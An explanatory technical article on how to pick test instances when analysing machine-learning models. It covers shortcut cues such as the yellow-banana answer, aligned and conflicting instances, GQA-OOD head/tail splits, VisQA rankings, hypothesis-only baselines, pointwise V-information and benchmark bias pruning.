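# Choosing examples for model analysis: ranking by likely shortcut use and comparing similar cases

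## What makes an example informative about a model

Example selection means deciding which inputs to examine closely when analyzing a machine-learning model. A test set may hold thousands of inputs, but an analyst might realistically have time for only forty, because each one involves reading the input, the correct answer, the model's answer and often some record of the model's internal computation. What the analyst can learn depends heavily on which forty they choose, because most inputs in an ordinary test set fit several quite different explanations of how the model reaches its answers.

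An instance, also called an example or a case, is one input to a model, together with its correct answer if there is one. One instance might be a photograph of a banana paired with the question "What colour is the banana?". A model could answer by finding the banana in the picture and registering its colour. It could also have learned in training that the answer to this question is nearly always "yellow", and give that answer whatever the picture shows. The second method uses a shortcut, which is a regularity in the data that often yields the right answer without the ability the task is supposed to test. The feature of the input that a shortcut relies on is its cue, in this case the word "banana" in a question about colour. *VQA* (2015), which introduced an early dataset of open-ended questions about images, used the banana question as an example of one that needs no image. *On the Cognition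 of Visual Question Answering Models and Human Intelligence* (2023) describes a 2019 experiment by Cadene and colleagues in which a model shown a green banana answered "yellow".

Ordinary testing does not reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where each shape appeared only in certain corners. The network could solve the task equally well using shape, the number of white pixels or location, and test images generated the same way could not show which it used. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had learned location.

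An instance is aligned with a shortcut if the shortcut gives the correct answer on it, and conflicting if the shortcut gives a wrong one. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) defines the terms in essentially this way. If the shortcut is to recognise bananas by their yellow colour, a yellow banana is aligned and a green one is conflicting. Both terms are relative to a particular shortcut, and neither implies that the model uses it. Nam and colleagues trained networks on images of digits in which colour and digit almost always went together. When tested on images without this link, a network trained to name the digit was 50.3% accurate, compared with 96.4% for a network trained without the link. A network trained to name the colour lost no accuracy, although the digit was just as good a shortcut for the colour.

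### The evidence in one banana

Suppose the analyst is weighing two explanations of a model's answers, using illustrative numbers. Under the first, the model relies on a shortcut and answers "yellow" 95% of the time, whatever the picture. Under the second, it uses the image and answers "yellow" for 90% of yellow bananas and 5% of green ones. The weight of an observed answer is its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. The analyst multiplies the prior odds by this ratio.

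On a yellow banana, the answer "yellow" favours the shortcut explanation by only 0.95 / 0.90, or 1.06 to 1. On a green banana, the same answer favours it by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 to 1. Any other answer on the green banana is equally informative, because it favours the alternative explanation by 19 to 1.

Using yellow bananas for all forty examples would not make up the difference. A shortcut model would typically answer "yellow" 38 times and something else twice. Each of the two other answers counts 2 to 1 against the shortcut (0.05 against 0.10), so the forty answers together favor it by about 1.95 to 1. Even this assumes that the answers are independent given the type of model, which would not hold for near-duplicate photographs.

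Random sampling is a poor way to find green bananas in a dataset. If 5% of the bananas are green, a random sample of 20 bananas has a 36% chance of including no green ones (0.95^20), and a sample of 40 still has a 13% chance.

A figure of 5% is plausible. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They counted the examples that supported or contradicted three shortcuts in MNLI, a standard training set for the task. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a sentence entails any other sentence built from its words. This shortcut had 2,158 supporting cases and 261 contradicting ones, so about 11% conflicted. For two narrower versions, the counts were 1,274 to 72 and 1,004 to 58, or roughly 5% conflicting in each. Of the 261 conflicting cases, 133 had a negation in the first sentence and none in the second,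 so a model could get them right by a different shortcut, "a dropped negation means contradiction". A correct answer on a conflicting instance is therefore evidence only against the shortcut it conflicts with.

When a dataset contains too few conflicting examples, researchers make them. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) does this for colour by asking a model which colours an object is likely to have, picking one of the five least likely common colours, and changing the photograph's hue while preserving texture and shading. This produced 575 recoloured images to compare with 575 originals.

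### What a wrong answer on a conflicting instance means

The banana arithmetic still applies to current models. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built 554 pairs of images that differ in the number of some familiar part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen vision-language models (which take both images and text) averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, so the altered images were not hard to see.

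The errors need to be sorted before they can show much about shortcuts. Alzahrani and colleagues divided the answers on altered images into correct, equal to the usual count (39.1%), and other (11.4%). *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) uses the same three categories. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) proposes a cruder measure for problems with two possible answers, which is one minus the accuracy on conflicting instances. This works well enough with two answers, because the only wrong answer is the one the shortcut gives. With more than two, it also counts ordinary mistakes. In CounterCount, it would put reliance on the usual count at 50.5%, although the models gave that count only 39.1% of the time.

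A model that gives the answer a shortcut would produce may lack the ability to answer correctly, or it may have that ability and fail to use it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) put 16 solved examples into the prompt without changing the model itself (*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*). For the largest model they tested, accuracy rose by 27.2 points on conflicting images and 2.9 points on aligned ones, which is good evidence that the model already had much of the ability. The evidence from the counting task is less clear because accuracy rose by 29.4 points on conflicting images but fell by 6.3 on aligned ones, so some of the gain may reflect a general shift away from the usual answer.

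### Four cells

Every banana question contains the cue, so these questions can't show what the model does without it. A fuller design varies the cue and the target separately. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the question "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?". The target is the hydrant, the cue is a road, and the suspected shortcut is to answer "yes" when there is a road and "no" when there isn't.

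| | Cue present (road) | Cue absent (no road) |
|---|---|---|
| **Target present (hydrant)** | Aligned. "Yes" fits both explanations. "No" points to some other fault. | Conflicting. "No" suggests that recognition depends on the road. |
| **Target absent (no hydrant)** | Conflicting. "Yes" suggests that the road alone can trigger the answer. | Aligned. "No" fits both explanations. The rate of "yes" gives the background level of false alarms. |

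Evidence of shortcut use comes from comparing pictures that match on whether the target is present but differ on whether the cue is. Llama-3.2, a model from 2024, recognised hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. On pictures without a hydrant, it wrongly reported one seven times as often when the picture showed a street. An analyst who reads only pictures that contain the target will miss these false alarms. The newer Qwen3.5-9B makes both kinds of error more often when the cue is misleading. On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, it recognised 96.9% of objects with the cue and 86.4% without, and its false alarm rate was 6.8% with the cue and 0.3% without. Hosseini and colleagues selected the cue with the largest gap for each kind of object, so these averages describe the strongest cues they found, not typical ones.

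Comparing different photographs can also mislead, however many are used, because they may differ in more than the feature being studied. Hydrants in warehouses may be smaller or worse lit than hydrants on streets, so an effect of size or lighting could be mistaken for an effect of the road. A minimal edit addresses this more directly by changing one feature of an instance and leaving the rest as it was.

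An analyst can complete the banana comparison by adding an object with no usual colour, such as a mug. If the model calls a green mug "green" but a green banana "yellow", it can evidently name the colour. If it gets both wrong, the problem may be unrelated to bananas. Wang and colleagues include a control of this kind, using abstract shapes for which no answer is more expected than another.

### Four reasons to select, and what each requires

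Conflicting instances are the best choice for some purposes, but an analyst looking for a shortcut that nobody has yet named cannot select them, because an instance conflicts only with a particular shortcut. At this stage, it helps to choose varied instances and look for some general sign that an easy guess would fail, such as a correct answer that is rare for its type of question. Rarity has to be judged within the type. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* that blue is an unusual answer for a rose and red an unusual one for a violet. The analyst should read correct answers as well as wrong ones, and treat any findings as hypotheses.

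To explain a particular failure, it helps to compare the failed instance with edited versions of it and with very similar instances, especially those the model got right. The cause may not be a shortcut. In *VisQA*, Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues (2021) traced a wrong answer about a knife to an object detector that had missed the knife.

Once an analyst has stated a hypothesis about a shortcut, they want conflicting instances, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, with aligned instances, where it gives the right one, as a control. For each of three shortcuts, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates that supported it and five that contradicted it, and generated 1,000 instances from each template. The four models they tested, all from 2019 or earlier, were almost always right where the shortcut was right. Where it was wrong, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, with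 chance at 50%. A test like this can be small if the two explanations predict very different answers. With the banana numbers, two independent green bananas that both get the answer "yellow" favor the shortcut explanation by 361 to 1.

To estimate how common a behaviour is, an analyst needs a random sample, or one with known selection probabilities that can be corrected for with weights. A set chosen for conflict gives badly wrong rates. If half of the forty bananas are green, a shortcut model errs on about half of the set, although in data with 5% green bananas it errs on about one in ten. It also matters which group the sample is drawn from. *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) reports a random sample of 100 mistakes that CLIP, an earlier model that matches images to text, made on colour questions. In about 50 of them, the model attached the colour of one object to another. In one image, it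 labelled a banana "black" because of the black-and-white portraits beside it. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is roughly ten points either way, and the 50% is a share of mistakes, so it doesn't estimate how often the confusion occurs across all colour questions.

### Reading and counting

Even a high accuracy figure doesn't make reading examples unnecessary. With 95% yellow bananas and 5% green ones, the shortcut model is right at least 90.25% of the time and the image-based model at most 90.25%, so comparing their overall accuracy would either produce a tie or wrongly favour the shortcut model. Something similar happens with real models. In CounterCount, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered images, where the open-weight Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6%.

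Computing accuracy separately for aligned and conflicting instances would fix this, but only if the analyst already knows the cue, and analysts usually discover cues by reading instances. Reading also reveals wrong reference answers and ambiguous pictures, which are not distinguished from the model's real errors in an accuracy figure.

The opposite mistake is to read a few dozen failures and generalise from them. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) looked at ten published error analyses and found that they covered between 50 and 200 errors each, often under 5% of the total. They then tested a belief that four of the ten experts in their user study had raised independently. These experts thought that BiDAF, a 2016 model that answers questions about a passage, went wrong when the passage contained a second item of the same type as the answer, such as another person's name. Overall,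 these rival items made almost no difference to accuracy. BiDAF was right 80% of the time when the answer was a named item such as a person or a date, and 79% of the time when the passage also contained a rival of the same type. The failures alone could not have shown this. They seemed to support the experts, because in 192 of them, 5.7% of all the model's errors, BiDAF had picked the wrong item of the right type.

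Wu and colleagues then replaced the wrongly chosen item with a meaningless symbol in all 192 cases. The model switched to the correct answer in 48%, still chose the same position in 23%, and moved to a different wrong answer in 29%. So rivals did cause many of these errors, even though rivals were not a special weakness of the model. The same study gives a reason to write down a precise definition of a behaviour before counting instances of it. When the experts tried to reproduce one error category from its published description, their groups ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors.

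## Ranking by how common the correct answer is

An analyst with no particular cue in mind can still rank instances by how unusual the correct answer is for that kind of question. A model that guesses from the question alone will tend to pick a common answer, which will be wrong when the correct answer is rare. The ranking needs only the questions, their correct answers and a way to group the questions, so the analyst can compute it before running any model.

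### Dividing a group into head and tail

The most precise version of this method comes from GQA-OOD, a benchmark Kervadec and colleagues introduced in 2020. "OOD" stands for "out of distribution", which here means rare compared with what a model usually sees. The benchmark's questions come from GQA, a collection of about 1.7 million questions about real photographs. GQA's creators generated the questions automatically from annotations of each picture's contents, so every question comes with a record of what it asks and what it is about.

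The procedure starts by using that record to put similar questions together, with colour questions about roses in one group and those about violets in another. Kervadec and colleagues then counted the correct answers within each group and dropped the groups where the answers were about equally common, since no single guess does well there. They measured balance with normalised entropy:

normalised entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log d

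Here d is the number of different answers in the group, and pᵢ is the share of its questions for which answer i is correct. The value is 1 when all the answers are equally common, and approaches 0 as one answer becomes correct for nearly all the questions. Groups with a value below 0.9 were kept.

In these groups, an answer belongs to the tail if it is correct for at most 1.2 times the group's mean number of questions per answer. All other answers belong to the head, and each question takes the label of its correct answer. The table applies this to an invented group of 100 questions about what is on a wall. The group has ten different answers, so the mean is 10 questions per answer and the cut-off is 12. Its normalised entropy is 0.79, so the group is kept.

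| Correct answer | Questions | Count ÷ mean | GQA-OOD rule | 20% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| picture | 40 | 4.0 | head | head |
| mirror | 20 | 2.0 | head | head |
| clock | 10 | 1.0 | tail | no label |
| poster, shelf, sign, lamp, flag | 8, 6, 5, 4, 3 | 0.8 to 0.3 | tail | no label |
| star, plate | 2 each | 0.2 | tail | tail |

The last column follows the rule in VisQA, the 2021 tool from the knife example. Jaunet and colleagues cite GQA-OOD for their labels but describe the head as the 20% most frequent answers and the tail as the 20% least frequent. If that means 20% of the different answers, the tail in this group shrinks from 40 questions to 4, and 36 questions get no label. It is also unclear how the rule works for yes/no questions, because 20% of two answers is less than one, yet the paper labels some yes/no questions as tail. The GQA-OOD rule avoids both problems, and the ratio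 in the third column can also rank questions individually, with the lowest values first.

GQA-OOD reports accuracy on the tail (acc-tail), on the head (acc-head) and on all questions (acc-all), along with the relative gap, which is (acc-head − acc-tail) / acc-tail. If a model gets 48 of 60 head questions and 16 of 40 tail questions right, its acc-head is 80%, its acc-tail is 40%, its acc-all is 64% and its relative gap is 100%. Dividing by acc-tail makes the gap look larger for weak models. LXMERT, a 2019 model and the best of those tested, scored 57.7% on the head and 49.8% on the tail, a difference of 7.9 points and a relative gap of 15.9%. A model that saw only the question scored 34.8% and 24.0%, a difference of 10.8 points but a relative gap of 45%.

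Experimental evidence suggests that tail accuracy responds to shortcut learning. Kervadec and colleagues trained BUTD, a 2018 model, on GQA's partly balanced standard training set and again on the raw, more lopsided data. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 60.7% and 59.8%. Accuracy on the tail, defined as answers with at most half the mean number of questions, was 33.8% after the balanced training and 29.5% after the raw training, a relative drop of 12.9%. With their strictest cut-off, the relative drop was 25.7%. This supports using tail accuracy to compare models, but not to explain why a model failed on a particular tail question.

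### VisQA's ranking of images

VisQA examines one instance at a time, so analysts need some way of choosing the instance. It displays a small version of LXMERT. An object detector first finds objects in the picture, and the model then combines them with the words of the question through attention, which sets how much each word or object draws on the others. The attention weights form tables called attention maps, and this model has 136 of them. An analyst can open a map to see, for example, which objects the word "knife" draws on. They can also type in a new question, or "prune" a map by replacing its weights with a plain average and seeing whether the answer changes.

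By default, the tool loads about 1,500 pairs of images and questions. It shows the images in a row, ordered by how likely their questions are to be answered with a statistical shortcut. Jaunet and colleagues call the score a head-to-tail ratio, but they also say that it rises as tail questions outnumber head questions, so it must be the reverse:

image score = number of tail questions / number of head questions

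An image with 6 tail questions and 2 head questions scores 3, and an image with 1 tail question and 5 head questions scores 0.2, so the analyst would see the first image long before the second.

The score is undefined for an image with no head questions, because computing it would require dividing by zero. This applies to 742 of the 9,406 images in GQA-OOD's validation set (about 8%), which have only tail questions. Another 2,774 images have no tail questions and would all tie at zero.

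Even where the score is defined, it is unreliable for images with few questions. The validation set has about 5.4 questions per image, so a single question can change an image's rank a lot. An image with 2 tail questions and 1 head question scores 2, while one with 9 tail and 5 head questions scores only 1.8, despite having much more evidence. One fix is to rank by (tail + 1) / (tail + head + 2). The image with 9 and 5 then scores 0.63 and ranks above the one with 2 and 1, which scores 0.60. An image with one tail question and no head questions scores 0.67 rather than infinity, but still ranks above both.

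With any adjustment of this kind, the score still describes a whole image, but analysts read individual questions. A quarter of the questions on the image that scored 3 are head questions. The image that scored 0.2 has one tail question, which would sit near the far end of the row even if its answer is the rarest in the whole dataset. Ranking the questions themselves by count divided by mean avoids this problem, and an analyst who wants several questions about the same picture can still group them afterwards. The experts who tried VisQA also named the selection of instances as its main limitation.

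### Opportunity and use

Both the image score and the question ratio depend only on the labels, so the ranking is the same whether or not a model uses the images. A guess based on common answers would probably fail on a high-ranked instance, which makes that instance useful for detecting the shortcut. Determining whether a model uses the shortcut requires its output.

Jaunet and colleagues use a separate rule, which flags a model as exploiting bias when its wrong answer is among the 20% most frequent for the question and the correct answer is among the 20% least frequent. Kervadec and colleagues use a similar rule with their own cut-offs. They also label a model as "reasoning" when it correctly gives a rare answer. They present both labels as estimates because there is no record of how the model reached its answers.

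LXMERT gave a head answer to 25% of tail questions by this kind of count. The figure rose to 42% when Kervadec and colleagues narrowed the tail to answers with at most 0.3 times the mean count. The model gave common answers more often when the correct answer was rarer, as we would expect if it used a frequency shortcut.

The flag is weaker evidence in a single case, and how weak depends on the number of possible answers. In a yes/no group where "no" is the head and "yes" is the tail, every wrong answer to a tail question is "no", so the flag would mark every such error whatever its cause. In the ten-answer wall group, a wrong answer picked at random from the other nine would be one of the two head answers 22% of the time. An analyst who counts flags should therefore separate groups with different numbers of possible answers and compare each count with what random errors would give.

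The flag can't find shortcuts behind correct answers either. Jaunet and colleagues showed the model a picture and asked "Is this a mirror or a sofa?", and it correctly answered "mirror". When they then asked "Is there a mirror in this image?", it answered "no". "Mirror" is the correct answer to the first question in 85% of cases in GQA, so the model may well have got it right without recognising the mirror. The problem showed up only because they asked a second question, and both the ranking and the flag would have missed this instance.

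### A knife and a hair dryer

In VisQA's main example, the question is "Is the knife in the top part of the photo?" and the knife is at the bottom. The model answered "yes" with over 95% confidence. A model that always gave the most common answer to similar questions would have been right, because "no" was correct for 67% of them in the dataset and "yes" for only 33%. The model's answer doesn't fit that shortcut, although it looks like a confident guess from the question.

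The frequency methods would have missed this failure. The question would not rank highly because its correct answer is the common one, and it would not be flagged because the model gave the rarer answer. GQA-OOD would probably have left out the whole group, since a split of 33% to 67% has a normalised entropy of about 0.91, just above the limit. A group with two answers qualifies only if the more common one is correct more than about 68% of the time.

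Jaunet and colleagues found the likely cause in the model's input. The object detector had missed the knife, and none of the attention maps linked the word "knife" to the right object. One linked it to several other objects, mostly fruit. The model therefore lacked the information it needed, though this doesn't explain why it answered "yes" rather than "no". The 33% figure is evidence only against the shortcut of giving the usual answer for this group. A model could still have learned another shortcut, such as answering "yes" to any question that mentions a knife in a picture of food.

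The hair-dryer case is less clear. Asked "What is the woman holding?", an improved version of the model answered "remote-control" instead of the correct "hair dryer". Jaunet and colleagues describe "remote-control" as a frequent answer, but also report that it is not among the ten most common answers to this question. Both can be true under the 20% rule if the group has at least 55 different answers, because the eleventh most common would then be in the top fifth. An answer in such a large group can count as "frequent" without being an obvious default.

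Here too the detector had missed the key object. But it had labelled other parts of the picture "television" and "knob", and some attention maps linked these to the words "holding" and "woman". When the researchers pruned those maps, the answer changed to "cell phone", a more common answer than "remote-control". So the wrong answer seems to have come partly from misleading information in the picture, and without it the model moved towards a more common guess.

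Something similar happened with the question "Is the person wearing shorts?" The model had correctly given the rare answer "yes", but pruning the maps that first connect words with objects changed its answer to "no", the most frequent one. These are only two cases, but they suggest that the model fell back on common answers when it couldn't connect the question to the picture. If so, a failure to see may lead the model to use a shortcut, and the two explanations don't always compete.

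### A model with perfect sight

The knife case led the researchers to ask how many failures on rare answers came from poor vision. They trained an "oracle" model that was given human annotations of the objects in each picture instead of the detector's output. Jaunet and colleagues report that on the difficult questions with rare correct answers, the oracle was about 80% accurate and the standard model about 20%.

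The gap was much smaller across all questions. In *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?* (2021), Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues report that the oracle answered 91.5% of GQA's validation questions correctly, compared with 61.7% for a model of the same design with ordinary visual input. Better visual information therefore raised accuracy by about 30 points overall and about 60 on the rarest answers. They argue that unreliable visual input makes statistical shortcuts easier for a model to learn, and that these shortcuts then fail on rare answers. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof that the oracle reasons rather than relying on shortcuts of its own.

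The comparison also changes more than the accuracy of the visual input. GQA generates its questions from the same annotations that the oracle receives, so the oracle gets the relevant facts in nearly the form the questions use. Its accuracy shows that the annotations contain enough information for a small model to answer most rare questions, but not how well the same model would do with a very good detector.

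The researchers also tested whether what the oracle had learned would help a model with ordinary vision. They started from the oracle's weights and continued training with the usual detector. Accuracy rose by almost the same amount on tail questions (from 42.9% to 48.5%) and head questions (from 49.5% to 55.5%). The researchers take the tail improvement as a sign of less reliance on shortcuts. Because head questions improved similarly, the result is good evidence that the method made the model better, but much weaker evidence that it reduced the model's bias towards common answers.

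### What a tail failure shows

The usual answer to a tail question is wrong, so a model that gives it may be using a frequency shortcut. That hypothesis is worth testing, since the same error could also come from a missed object, a misread question or a mistake in the reference answer. Mistaken reference answers are likely to collect in the tail, because a random labelling error on a question with a common answer will usually replace it with a rare one. Synonyms can also distort the counts. Some models answered "bike" and others "bicycle" to the GQA-OOD question "What is the man on?". If a dataset counts these as different answers, each looks rarer than it should.

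If the model's wrong answer is also rare, the shortcut is a poor explanation and the visual input is a better place to start. In either case, the analyst should check what the model received before interpreting how the model used it. If the model has a separate object detector, the analyst can look at the list of detected objects. Many newer models process the image directly and have no such list, so the analyst might instead ask the model whether the object is in the image at all.

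A correct answer to a tail question is some evidence that the model used the picture, but not proof. Kervadec and colleagues tested a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the question type, and it was right on 17.8% of tail questions. This is possible because the baseline took its answers from the training set and used broader groups than the ones that define the tail. An answer can be rare in a narrow group but common in a wider one, and the model may have learned a different grouping from the one that defines the tail.

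### Frequency splits and models of 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use frequency splits, mainly to test methods for reducing bias. In *OAD-Promoter*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) evaluated a method on GQA-OOD's head and tail sets, but their main language models were GPT-3 (2020) and OPT (2022). Published GQA-OOD scores for models released in 2025 or 2026 appear to be rare or nonexistent.

An older benchmark, VQA-CP, remains more popular. It rearranges a dataset so that the common answers in training differ from those in testing. The best models of 2018 lost more than 20 points on it, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such tests. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) still describes the two versions of VQA-CP as the main benchmarks for studying bias in visual question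 answering. However, a good score on VQA-CP can be misleading. One bias-reduction method that Kervadec and colleagues tested raised BUTD's accuracy on VQA-CP from 40.1% to 52.0%, but lowered its accuracy on GQA-OOD's tail questions from 42.1% to 32.2%.

Recent work has also found that answer frequency only partly explains model bias. *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias* (2026) defines a rare answer to a counting question as one with a frequency below 10%. It found that the model's errors on these questions did not always lean towards frequent answers, and attributed part of the bias to the visual side of the model.

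A more basic problem is that frequency counts are less informative about current general-purpose models. GQA-OOD was designed for models trained on GQA, so researchers could count the answers the models had seen. When a model is trained on a large part of the internet, the counts in one dataset are only a rough guide to which answers its training made more likely. Some studies therefore estimate this for each item. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) scores how strongly the language favours a particular completion. On 2,839 items, higher scores went with fewer correct completions in both sizes of Gemma 3 tested. Other studies give the model the question without the image or video. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) found that leading models could answer 40–60% of the questions in video benchmarks this way.

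Another option is to choose subjects whose usual answer is common knowledge and record that answer in advance. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) does this with altered pictures, such as a three-legged bird or an Adidas-like logo with four stripes. Its "bias rate" is the share of answers that match the usual one. This is similar to VisQA's flag but doesn't require frequency counts. Across five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, the rate was 75.7%.

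All five models scored 100% on the unaltered pictures. This shows that they recognised the subjects, but not that they could count, because the usual answer is correct for those pictures. Removing the background from the altered pictures raised accuracy by 21 points. The models could evidently count some of these features, but had failed to do so when the rest of the picture suggested the usual answer.

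## Ranking with a model that sees only part of the input

Answer counts can show that a question has an easy default answer, but a model may also guess from the wording, the answer options or general knowledge. A partial-input model covers all of these shortcuts at once. The analyst withholds the part of each input that the task is meant to require, such as the image, and has a model answer from the rest. The bias score is the probability this model still gives to the correct answer. A score of 0.93 on the banana question would mean a model hardly needs the picture to get it right.

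### From hypothesis-only tests to a score in bits

The method became well known through natural language inference, the sentence-pair task that McCoy and colleagues studied. The correct label is entailment, contradiction or neutral, and it should depend on both the first sentence (the premise) and the second (the hypothesis). In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a model on the hypotheses alone for each of ten datasets. On six of them, it beat the baseline of always giving the most common label. On SNLI, one of the largest, it scored 69.0%, against 34.3% for that baseline. On another dataset, it scored 86.6%, against 80.6% for the best published model that saw both sentences.

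Part of the explanation is how people wrote the data. For SNLI, crowd workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In an example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks. The contradicting hypothesis is that she is not taking money for any of her sticks, and the entailed one is that there are at least three people on the loading dock. Workers often used negation in contradicting hypotheses and vaguer wording in entailed ones, so the hypothesis alone gives hints about the label.

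A raw probability mixes these hints with the overall frequency of each answer. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, separate the two with a measure called pointwise V-information, or PVI. The V stands for the family of models doing the predicting, because information that one family can use may be useless to another. For an input x with correct answer y:

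PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

Here g′ is a model trained on the inputs and their answers. The model g has the same design but is trained on empty inputs (∅), so it can learn only how common each answer is. PVI measures, in bits, how much seeing x raises the log probability of the correct answer, and the analyst computes it on instances that neither model trained on. To measure shortcuts, x should be the partial input, such as the question without its image. *Data Checklist* (2024) similarly applies V-information to chosen features of the input.

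Suppose a question has four equally common answers, so that g gives each 0.25. If the blind model gives the correct answer 0.90, the PVI is 1.85 bits. If it gives 0.10, the PVI is −1.32 bits, which means the text makes the correct answer look less likely. Now suppose that "no" is correct for 80% of the questions in a dataset. If the blind model gives "no" 0.90, the PVI is only 0.17 bits, because g gives it 0.80. PVI therefore discounts the overall frequency of an answer. An analyst who also wants to catch reliance on that frequency should rank by the blind model's probability for the correct answer.

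A low PVI can indicate a labelling error when the model sees the full input, but with a partial input it may simply mean that the missing part matters. Using full inputs, Ethayarajh and colleagues found mislabelled sentences among the lowest-scoring instances of CoLA, a set of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. One of the lowest, at −3.5 bits, was "Cynthia chewed.", labelled ungrammatical. The scores also depend on the model. Correlations between the full-input PVI of four language models from 2018 and 2019 were above 0.80 on SNLI but only between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA.

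### Training on the test set

A hypothesis-only model normally learns from a separate training set, but many benchmarks for vision-language models have only a test set. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) get around this with a method they call the Test-set Stress-Test, described in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*.

The procedure splits the test questions at random into five parts, or folds. A text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, trains on the questions, options and correct answers of four folds and then answers the fifth. Repeating this for each fold gives every question a score from a model that never trained on it. For a multiple-choice question, the bias score s(x) is the probability of the correct option. For a question with a numerical answer, it measures how close the model's number is to the correct one. The benchmark's overall score is the mean of s(x). On one modern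 processor, the procedure took about 36 minutes for 5,130 questions.

Brown and colleagues also score each question with the same language model before this training. They call this the zero-shot score, s_ZS(x), and subtract it:

Δs(x) = s(x) − s_ZS(x)

The zero-shot score reflects what the model can already predict from its general training. The difference estimates how much it gained by learning the patterns of this test set.

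| Benchmark | Content | Zero-shot | After training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Spatial questions about videos of rooms | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | Counting, position and depth in images | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | Questions chosen because they need the image | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| MMMU | College-level questions in many subjects | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large gains use templated questions whose answers follow patterns. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". Among CV-Bench questions that ask which of two objects is closer, books are the correct answer in 60 of the 64 that include them, and a bookcase is correct in none of the 42 that include one.

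A blind test without training would have missed much of this. Qwen2-7B initially scored about the same on MMStar and on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (24.2 and 25.5), but training raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. A small gain, as on MMMU, doesn't show that a benchmark requires images either. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, probably by using subject knowledge. The gain on CV-Bench is rather unstable, ranging from about 13 to 18 points across repeated runs and different folds.

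Random folds can exaggerate the gain because several questions may be about the same scene, and a model can use what it learns from one to answer another. When Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about a scene in one fold, the VSI-Bench gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

### A random forest that names its cues

A high s(x) from a language model doesn't show which cue made the question easy. Brown and colleagues therefore offer a second version that uses a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Its inputs are features that a person defines for each type of question, such as the object's category or the average size of that category in the training folds. The forest trains in seconds on an ordinary processor and shows how much each feature contributed.

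On VSI-Bench questions about object size, the forest scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for a baseline that uses only common answers. Nearly all of its success came from one feature, the category's average size. Dishwashers, for instance, averaged 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a model can estimate a dishwasher's size without seeing it.

Hand-made features can leak the answer. For a depth question, one possible feature is how often its correct answer was also correct for the same pair of objects in the other folds. Computing this feature requires knowing the correct answer to the question being scored. One can check for such leaks by shuffling the correct answers within the held-out fold and recomputing its features. If a feature's value changes, that feature depends on the answer and must be removed.

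### Pruning against a random control

Brown and colleagues use the scores to remove questions from benchmarks. Their procedure, iterative bias pruning, deletes a batch of the highest-scoring questions, retrains the scoring model on the rest, and repeats until it has removed a set number of questions or no remaining score exceeds a threshold. Retraining matters because each deletion changes the patterns in the remaining questions. For example, removing many counting questions whose answer is "2" may make "3" the new best guess.

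To judge the result, they measure the gap between a model's accuracy with and without vision, both before and after pruning. The gap should widen if pruning removes questions that a model can answer blind. Deleting half a benchmark could also change the gap by chance, so for comparison they delete the same number of questions at random.

Hand-written filters for each question type gave the clearest result, removing 54% of VSI-Bench. For a video model trained on similar questions, the blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and the sighted score from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap between the two scores grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while random deletion left it at 12.4. Automatic pruning within each question type widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points. When the automatic procedure instead ranked all the multiple-choice questions together and all the numerical ones together, and removed about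 a fifth of the benchmark, the gap stayed at 12.4.

On MMMU, removing the 100 questions with the highest Δs(x) raised another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5. A thousand random deletions of the same size gave gaps from 4.6 to 8.8, so the ranking had no detectable benefit. Without the random control, the increase could have been mistaken for a small benefit of the ranking.

### Which ranking, and which end

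The two scores can rank the same questions in opposite orders. Suppose question A has an s(x) of 0.90 and a zero-shot score of 0.85, while question B has 0.80 and 0.30. Ranking by s(x) puts A first. The difference Δs(x) is 0.05 for A and 0.50 for B, so ranking by Δs(x) puts B first.

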